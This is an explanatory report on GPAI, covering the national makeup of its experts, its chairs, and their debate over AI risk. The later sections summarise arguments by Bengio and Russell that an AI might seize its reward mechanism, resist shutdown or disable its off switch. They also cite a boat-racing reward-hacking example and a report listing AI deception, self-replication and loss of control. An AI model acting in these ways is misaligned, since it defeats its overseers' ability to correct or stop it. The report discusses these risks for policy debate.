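Senegal had three experts, the number its government could nominate. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye worked on a training programme at the Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University. Massamba Badiane was an official in the ministry for the digital economy. Ndeye Fatou Mboup ran a company called The Smart Granary, advised the World Bank on AI and was president of African Women in AI. None of them was in the future of work group.

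Both people GPAI listed under Israel worked for its government. Yuval Roitman, in responsible AI, came from the Ministry of Justice, and GPAI listed the employer of Dani Chorin, in data governance, only as "Israeli Government". When Israel joined, Joanna Shields, then chair of the expert group, told Al-Monitor that she expected it to contribute through scientists, companies and civil society. Israel has plenty of all three, so the choice of two officials looks deliberate.

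### Experts from outside the membership

UNESCO, which took part in GPAI as an observer, recommended six of the 2020 experts. Two of them, Julie Owono and Carolina Aguerre, can be identified with certainty because the 2021 lists have "UNESCO" beside their names. Aguerre's entry was "Argentina / UNESCO" in 2021 and "Argentina" in 2022, although Argentina joined only at the 2022 summit.

UNESCO chose Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and Teki Akuetteh Falconer, a Ghanaian from the Africa Digital Rights Hub, for data governance. Gillwald co-led a project on data justice, meaning fairness in who benefits from data and who is harmed by it. According to GPAI, the project's guidance was to be tested with 12 organisations representing low- and middle-income countries. UNESCO's other two choices, Helani Galpaya of the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia and Dorothy Gordon, who chaired UNESCO's Information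 for All Programme, attended the innovation group as observers in 2021 and were full experts a year later. By 2023 only Falconer remained, and only Ghana was listed beside her name.

Other experts came from countries that were neither members nor connected with UNESCO. In 2022, GPAI listed Konstantinos Votis of the Greek research centre CERTH and Risto Uuk, an Estonian at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The 2023 list added Juan David Gutierrez of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, Tom Ogada, who ran an innovation consultancy in Kenya, and Andrea Jacobs of Code Caribbean in Antigua and Barbuda.

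Most of them probably nominated themselves. In November 2021, probably before the experts chosen in the first open competition took their seats, everyone listed from outside the membership had UNESCO beside their name. The other names appear only on later lists. But members could also nominate foreigners, so the timing doesn't show how any particular expert was chosen.

Egypt never joined the partnership, but its government nominated an observer to the innovation group in 2021, according to GPAI. This was presumably Golestan Radwan, an adviser to the Egyptian minister responsible for AI and the only Egyptian among the group's observers. She was a full expert by 2023.

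### Did poorer countries gain ground?

GPAI repeatedly expressed regret in its reports about how few experts came from poorer countries. Two years after the responsible AI group's first appeal, Shields wrote that the partnership needed "to be inclusive" and to work more with the Global South. In 2023, GPAI still wanted more countries represented, "especially middle-low-income countries".

Counting each person once, by listed country, gives the following totals for the three regions with most of the world's poorer countries.

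| Listed country is in | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| South Asia | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| All three regions | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| All experts on the lists | 113 | 180 | 125 |
| Share from the three regions | 19% | 18% | 19% |

The 2023 report gives a total of 150 experts but names only 125 different people. The share from these regions barely changed, but the mix of countries did. India and Mexico accounted for 16 of the 21 experts in 2020 but only nine of the 24 in 2023, and the number of countries rose from six to ten. Brazil, Argentina and Senegal added ten people, but Mexico alone lost six. Including the seven experts from Serbia and Türkiye, which are also poorer than most members, would raise the 2023 share to 25%, a real gain but mostly in and around Europe.

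The shortage affected the work. By 2020 the future of work group had collected 54 examples of AI in workplaces, of which 54% came from Western Europe and 20% from Northern America. The rest came from Eastern Europe and from East and Southeast Asia, with none from Africa, Latin America or India. Students gathered the next 30 in Canada, France, Italy and Spain. Later plans included a group of students in India and a project on generative AI and jobs in South America.

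Admission rules may have made it harder for poorer countries to join. GPAI (2021) declared membership open to developing countries, but one criterion was the level of expertise among AI specialists in the applicant's region. The Steering Committee assessed applications before the Council voted, and the committee's first five government seats went to France, Canada, the United States, Italy and Japan, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. All five belong to the G7. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated France's AI strategy, described GPAI to Al-Monitor as a group of countries with advanced AI technology.

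Colombia, Greece and Estonia have joined since the merger, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Kenya, Ghana and Egypt have not, and Senegal is still the only African member.

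## What have the chairs and best-known experts said about AI risk?

GPAI's best-known experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they argued about it mostly after leaving the partnership. While in office, the chairs wrote mainly about bias, misinformation and misuse. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the responsible AI group until January 2022, now thinks advanced AI could escape human control and endanger humanity. Several of his former colleagues think the real problem is the people and companies that build and use AI.

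### Who led the experts

The MEG had two chairs between late 2020 and the merger with the OECD. Joanna Shields, who ran the drug discovery company BenevolentAI, wrote in GPAI's 2022 report that she had held the post for two years and was handing over to Inma Martínez, a technology adviser and lecturer. The working groups had more turnover. Bengio and Chatila recalled in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* (2020) that Canada and France had invited the first two co-chairs of the responsible AI group.

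| Group | 2020 | November 2022 | November 2023 | About 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts (MEG) | Joanna Shields | Shields, then Inma Martínez | Martínez | Martínez |
| Responsible AI | Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila | Catherine Régis, Chatila | Régis, Chatila | Amir Banifatemi, Francesca Rossi |
| Data governance | Jeni Tennison, Maja Bogataj Jančič | Tennison, Bogataj Jančič | Tennison, Bogataj Jančič | Bertrand Monthubert, Shameek Kundu |
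| Future of work | Yuko Harayama, Wilhelm Bauer | Matthias Peissner, Uday B. Desai | Peissner, Lucía Velasco | Alexandre Shee, Velasco |
| Innovation and commercialization | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, Jean-François Gagné | Soulié-Fogelman, Laurence Liew | Soulié-Fogelman, Liew | Not known |

The working group names in the last column come from GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* and the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*.

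### What the chairs said in office

Bengio and Chatila opened GPAI's first report on responsible AI, in November 2020, by warning that AI could hurt whole communities if people developed and used it in "careless or devious ways". They did not suggest that AI might do harm by pursuing its own goals. They proposed committees on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance, and only the governance committee might have worked on testing AI systems for safety.

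In November 2022, Shields wrote that people had to stop AI from undermining freedom, human rights and equality, and that countries must not each make their own rules. A year later, Martínez thought that advanced AI had made things much worse. In GPAI's 2023 report, she listed harms including algorithmic inequality, bias, misinformation on a huge scale and damage to young people's mental health. She also mentioned that other people accused AI researchers of having built something that could destroy the world.

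In October 2023, while Tennison was still a co-chair, her organisation, Connected by Data, helped organise an open letter to the British prime minister about the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories objected that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks and shut out the workers and communities whom AI was already affecting.

The future of work group worried about jobs. Its experts wrote in GPAI's *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response* (2023) that the future of many workers, whom they called the "Big Unknown", depended on decisions nobody had yet made. Shee later told Canadian parliamentarians that these workers made up 8% of the working population.

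Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, led a panel on the future of AI research for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the researchers surveyed for the panel's March 2025 report, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Rossi may not share this view, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

GPAI's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 contain no individual statement about AI risk from any other co-chair in the table. Régis, Bogataj Jančič, Peissner and Soulié-Fogelman, for example, appear only as leaders of groups that wrote collectively.

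### How Bengio changed his mind

Before GPAI, Bengio was known for a broader concern with AI's effects on society. The OECD's profile of him mentions his work on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic AI risk for years without taking them to heart. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed that within a few months. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take between a few years and two decades.

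By then he had signed two public statements. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (May 2023) said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. He may still have been a GPAI expert when he signed them, since his term probably ran until mid-2023.

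Bengio set out his reasoning in the essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (May 2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a biological machine, so other machines can in principle match its intelligence.
2. Such machines would soon surpass people, because computers can copy themselves and share what they learn far faster than people can.
3. A superhuman system that acts on its own could be catastrophic if its goals do not fully include human wellbeing.

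He described several ways a system could end up with such goals. Somebody might deliberately give it a destructive aim, or a well-meaning developer might specify its reward badly. A system trained to collect rewards could learn that seizing control of the reward mechanism yields more reward than doing the task, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. A system might also resist being switched off, even if nobody had intended that, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it keeps running.

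The second step is weaker than the first, because even if a machine can match the brain, we can't infer from that how quickly it would surpass the brain or whether people would give it enough freedom to act. Bengio doesn't claim to know how likely a disaster is. He argues for acting because the loss could be irreversible and nobody has shown how to prevent it.

Bengio's proposals have become more technical over time. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (October 2023), he called for tighter regulation and an international network of publicly funded laboratories to study defences against rogue AI. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Stuart Russell and other researchers asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

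In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but it would have no goals in the world. It could also check the actions of AI agents and block those that looked too dangerous. Someone could still turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve an aim, so the plan also depends on rules about its use. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build a Scientist AI.

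He also chaired an international review of the evidence, which drew on 100 experts and an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, according to UCT Libraries' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The review reflects his own opinion less clearly than his essays do, because it reports disagreement among researchers about how likely loss of control is. He kept some contact with GPAI, addressing its November 2024 plenary by video, as Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* shows.

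### Russell and Clark on losing control

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made a similar argument before GPAI existed. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traced the danger to the standard practice of giving an AI a fixed objective. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a robot that is capable enough has a reason to disable the switch. Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

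Stuart Russell was an observer in 2020 and a full expert by November 2023. In July 2023 he testified at the same Senate hearing as Bengio and asked for an off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and for the recall of products that violate safety rules. Both men later signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Russell and Rossi have also co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI futures.

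Jack Clark took a milder position while he was in GPAI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Clark, who had by then co-founded the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments should measure what AI systems can do, because otherwise they could not react in time. In October 2025, at least two years after leaving GPAI, he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". One of his examples was an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles and crashing into things instead of finishing the race.

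David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Clark's commercial interest is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't explain why Bengio and Russell, who are academics, reached much the same conclusion.

### The objections, and the replies to them

**Responsibility lies with people.** Virginia Dignum, who stayed in GPAI throughout, studies how organisations can use AI responsibly. The chapter on responsible AI in GPAI's 2022 report cites her paper *Responsible Artificial Intelligence – from Principles to Practice* (2022) and makes a similar argument. According to the chapter, machines cannot bear responsibility for their decisions, and the people and institutions that shape AI should bear it. On this view, asking whether a system gives correct answers is too narrow, because the consequences depend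 on where and why it is used.

Joanna Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that making AI systems legal persons would let their owners escape liability. While in GPAI, Bryson argued in *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI* (2022) that the EU's AI law should define AI broadly, so that developers could not avoid their duties by disputing whether their software counted as AI.

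Bengio and Russell also want developers to be liable, so they disagree with Dignum and Bryson less than it seems. They reply that being responsible for a system is not the same as controlling it. A company can accept full liability for a system and still fail to specify what it should do, and suing the company afterwards doesn't help if the damage is permanent. Dignum and Bryson have a stronger case when they object to language like Clark's "creature", which makes it easy to forget who built the system.

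**General intelligence is a confused idea.** Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argued in *The Atomic Human* (2024), published after he had left GPAI, that "artificial general intelligence" makes no more sense than an "artificial general vehicle", because the best vehicle depends on the journey. He wrote that human intelligence developed under a severe limit on how fast people can communicate, and that computers do not share that limit, so human and machine intelligence cannot be measured on one scale.

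Bengio draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He sees machines' faster communication as one reason to expect them to overtake people. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he added that waiting for certainty is unwise because laws and treaties take years. Lawrence's analogy is a good argument against ranking intelligence on a single scale, but a weaker one against Bengio, because a machine that surpassed people only at hacking, persuasion and AI research could still be dangerous.

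Tennison's organisation helped to write the letter complaining that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Bengio answered this complaint in the same 2024 essay, arguing that society can deal with both, and that money and attention for one need not come at the other's expense. That is true in principle, but a summit has a limited number of sessions and seats, and the complaint about Bletchley was about who got them.

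Robert Atkinson, who runs a Washington think tank on technology policy, published *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, four years before he joined GPAI. He argued that mass unemployment, the end of privacy and human extinction were myths, and that believing them could lead governments to slow a technology that would raise incomes and improve health. He and David Moschella repeated the broader case in *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), after Atkinson had left GPAI.

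Bengio's side replies that the two errors are unequal, because society can make up for slower growth later but cannot undo extinction. This argument holds only if there is some reason to think the probability of extinction is more than negligible. Otherwise it would justify banning almost anything. Atkinson has to show that the danger is negligible, and his 2016 report can no longer do that because it relied partly on how limited AI was at the time.

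**Weapons and everyday misuse are the urgent problem.** In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that machines would improve themselves in a runaway spiral. He argued that each gain might be harder to achieve than the last, and that some problems grow faster than any increase in computing power. He did not deny that machines might become more intelligent than people. His book *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), published while he was in GPAI, covers killer robots, biased algorithms and the loss of privacy.

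Bengio's argument requires only capable, badly directed systems, not a runaway spiral. Walsh and Russell agree on weapons, and both signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They could not pursue the ban through GPAI, because its rules excluded defence.

### From "weakly controllable" models to the SAFE project

Bengio, Clark, Dignum, Bryson, Lawrence, Atkinson and Walsh were still on the list in November 2022, when the experts issued their first joint report. ChatGPT came out eight days after that month's Tokyo meeting. The report already describes foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such chatbots, as "very opaque" and "weakly controllable". But the dangers the experts saw in this were misinformation and fraud by people who obtained the models. They also said that companies did most of the research because only companies could afford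 the computing power.

In early 2023 the United States asked Martínez for a quick analysis of generative AI. She called a town hall of governments and experts, which met on 15 May. Governments asked about copyright, personal data, discrimination, threats to democracy and who would be liable for mistakes. The experts recommended giving public-interest scientists the resources to develop AI, so that companies would not be the only ones doing it. Bengio's essay on rogue AI appeared the same month, but GPAI did not mention loss of control in its account of the town hall.

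Two months later, in a paper listed in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, experts in the responsible AI group argued that a company should have to provide a tool for recognising an advanced model's output before releasing the model to the public. Chatila, Russell and Bengio, who did not all agree about the risk of extinction, co-wrote a later journal version with others.

The town hall also led to the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project, the first project to span all four working groups. Martínez and Cyrus Hodes, an AI entrepreneur, led it with a group of 18 experts, according to NICT (2025), the Japanese research institute that runs GPAI's Tokyo centre. The project published two reports in 2025.

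*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) is much closer to Bengio's view than anything GPAI had published before it. It opens with the risk of human extinction and cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. It sorts risks into malicious use, side effects on society, and misalignment, meaning systems that do not follow human intentions. Misalignment includes deception, self-replication and loss of control.

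The project's main product was a database of about 80 articles that links each risk to possible remedies, so a policymaker can see which risks have none. It is less useful for choosing between remedies, because it mostly lists them, with little on how well they work. The report also looks unfinished, because the published version has a placeholder where the database's web address should be.

The funders and researchers may help explain the change in tone. One funder was the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, and a French AI safety centre led the research. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, another funder, has since expanded the database into a project called GRASP, according to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*.

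Martínez led the other report, dated June 2025. In *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) first recommended that governments bring together work on AI safety and AI fairness, arguing that safety cannot succeed if it ignores human rights. They also wanted governments to record AI failures the way engineers record failures in aircraft and power stations.

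Their sixth recommendation is the most drastic. Its heading mentions only closer monitoring of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, but in the text beneath it they urge governments to "challenge companies to stop their developments". In the foreword, they cite unnamed researchers who expected a point of no return around 2027 or 2028 unless training methods changed. An addendum from September 2025 includes a warning that agents with badly specified rewards may "exploit loopholes", which is close to the mechanism Bengio and Russell describe. This was a considerable shift for Martínez, who had listed bias and misinformation as the main dangers two years earlier.

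Neither SAFE report is an agreed GPAI position. Both carry a notice that member governments did not approve them, and Bengio, Clark, Bryson, Lawrence, Atkinson and Walsh had all left before the project began.
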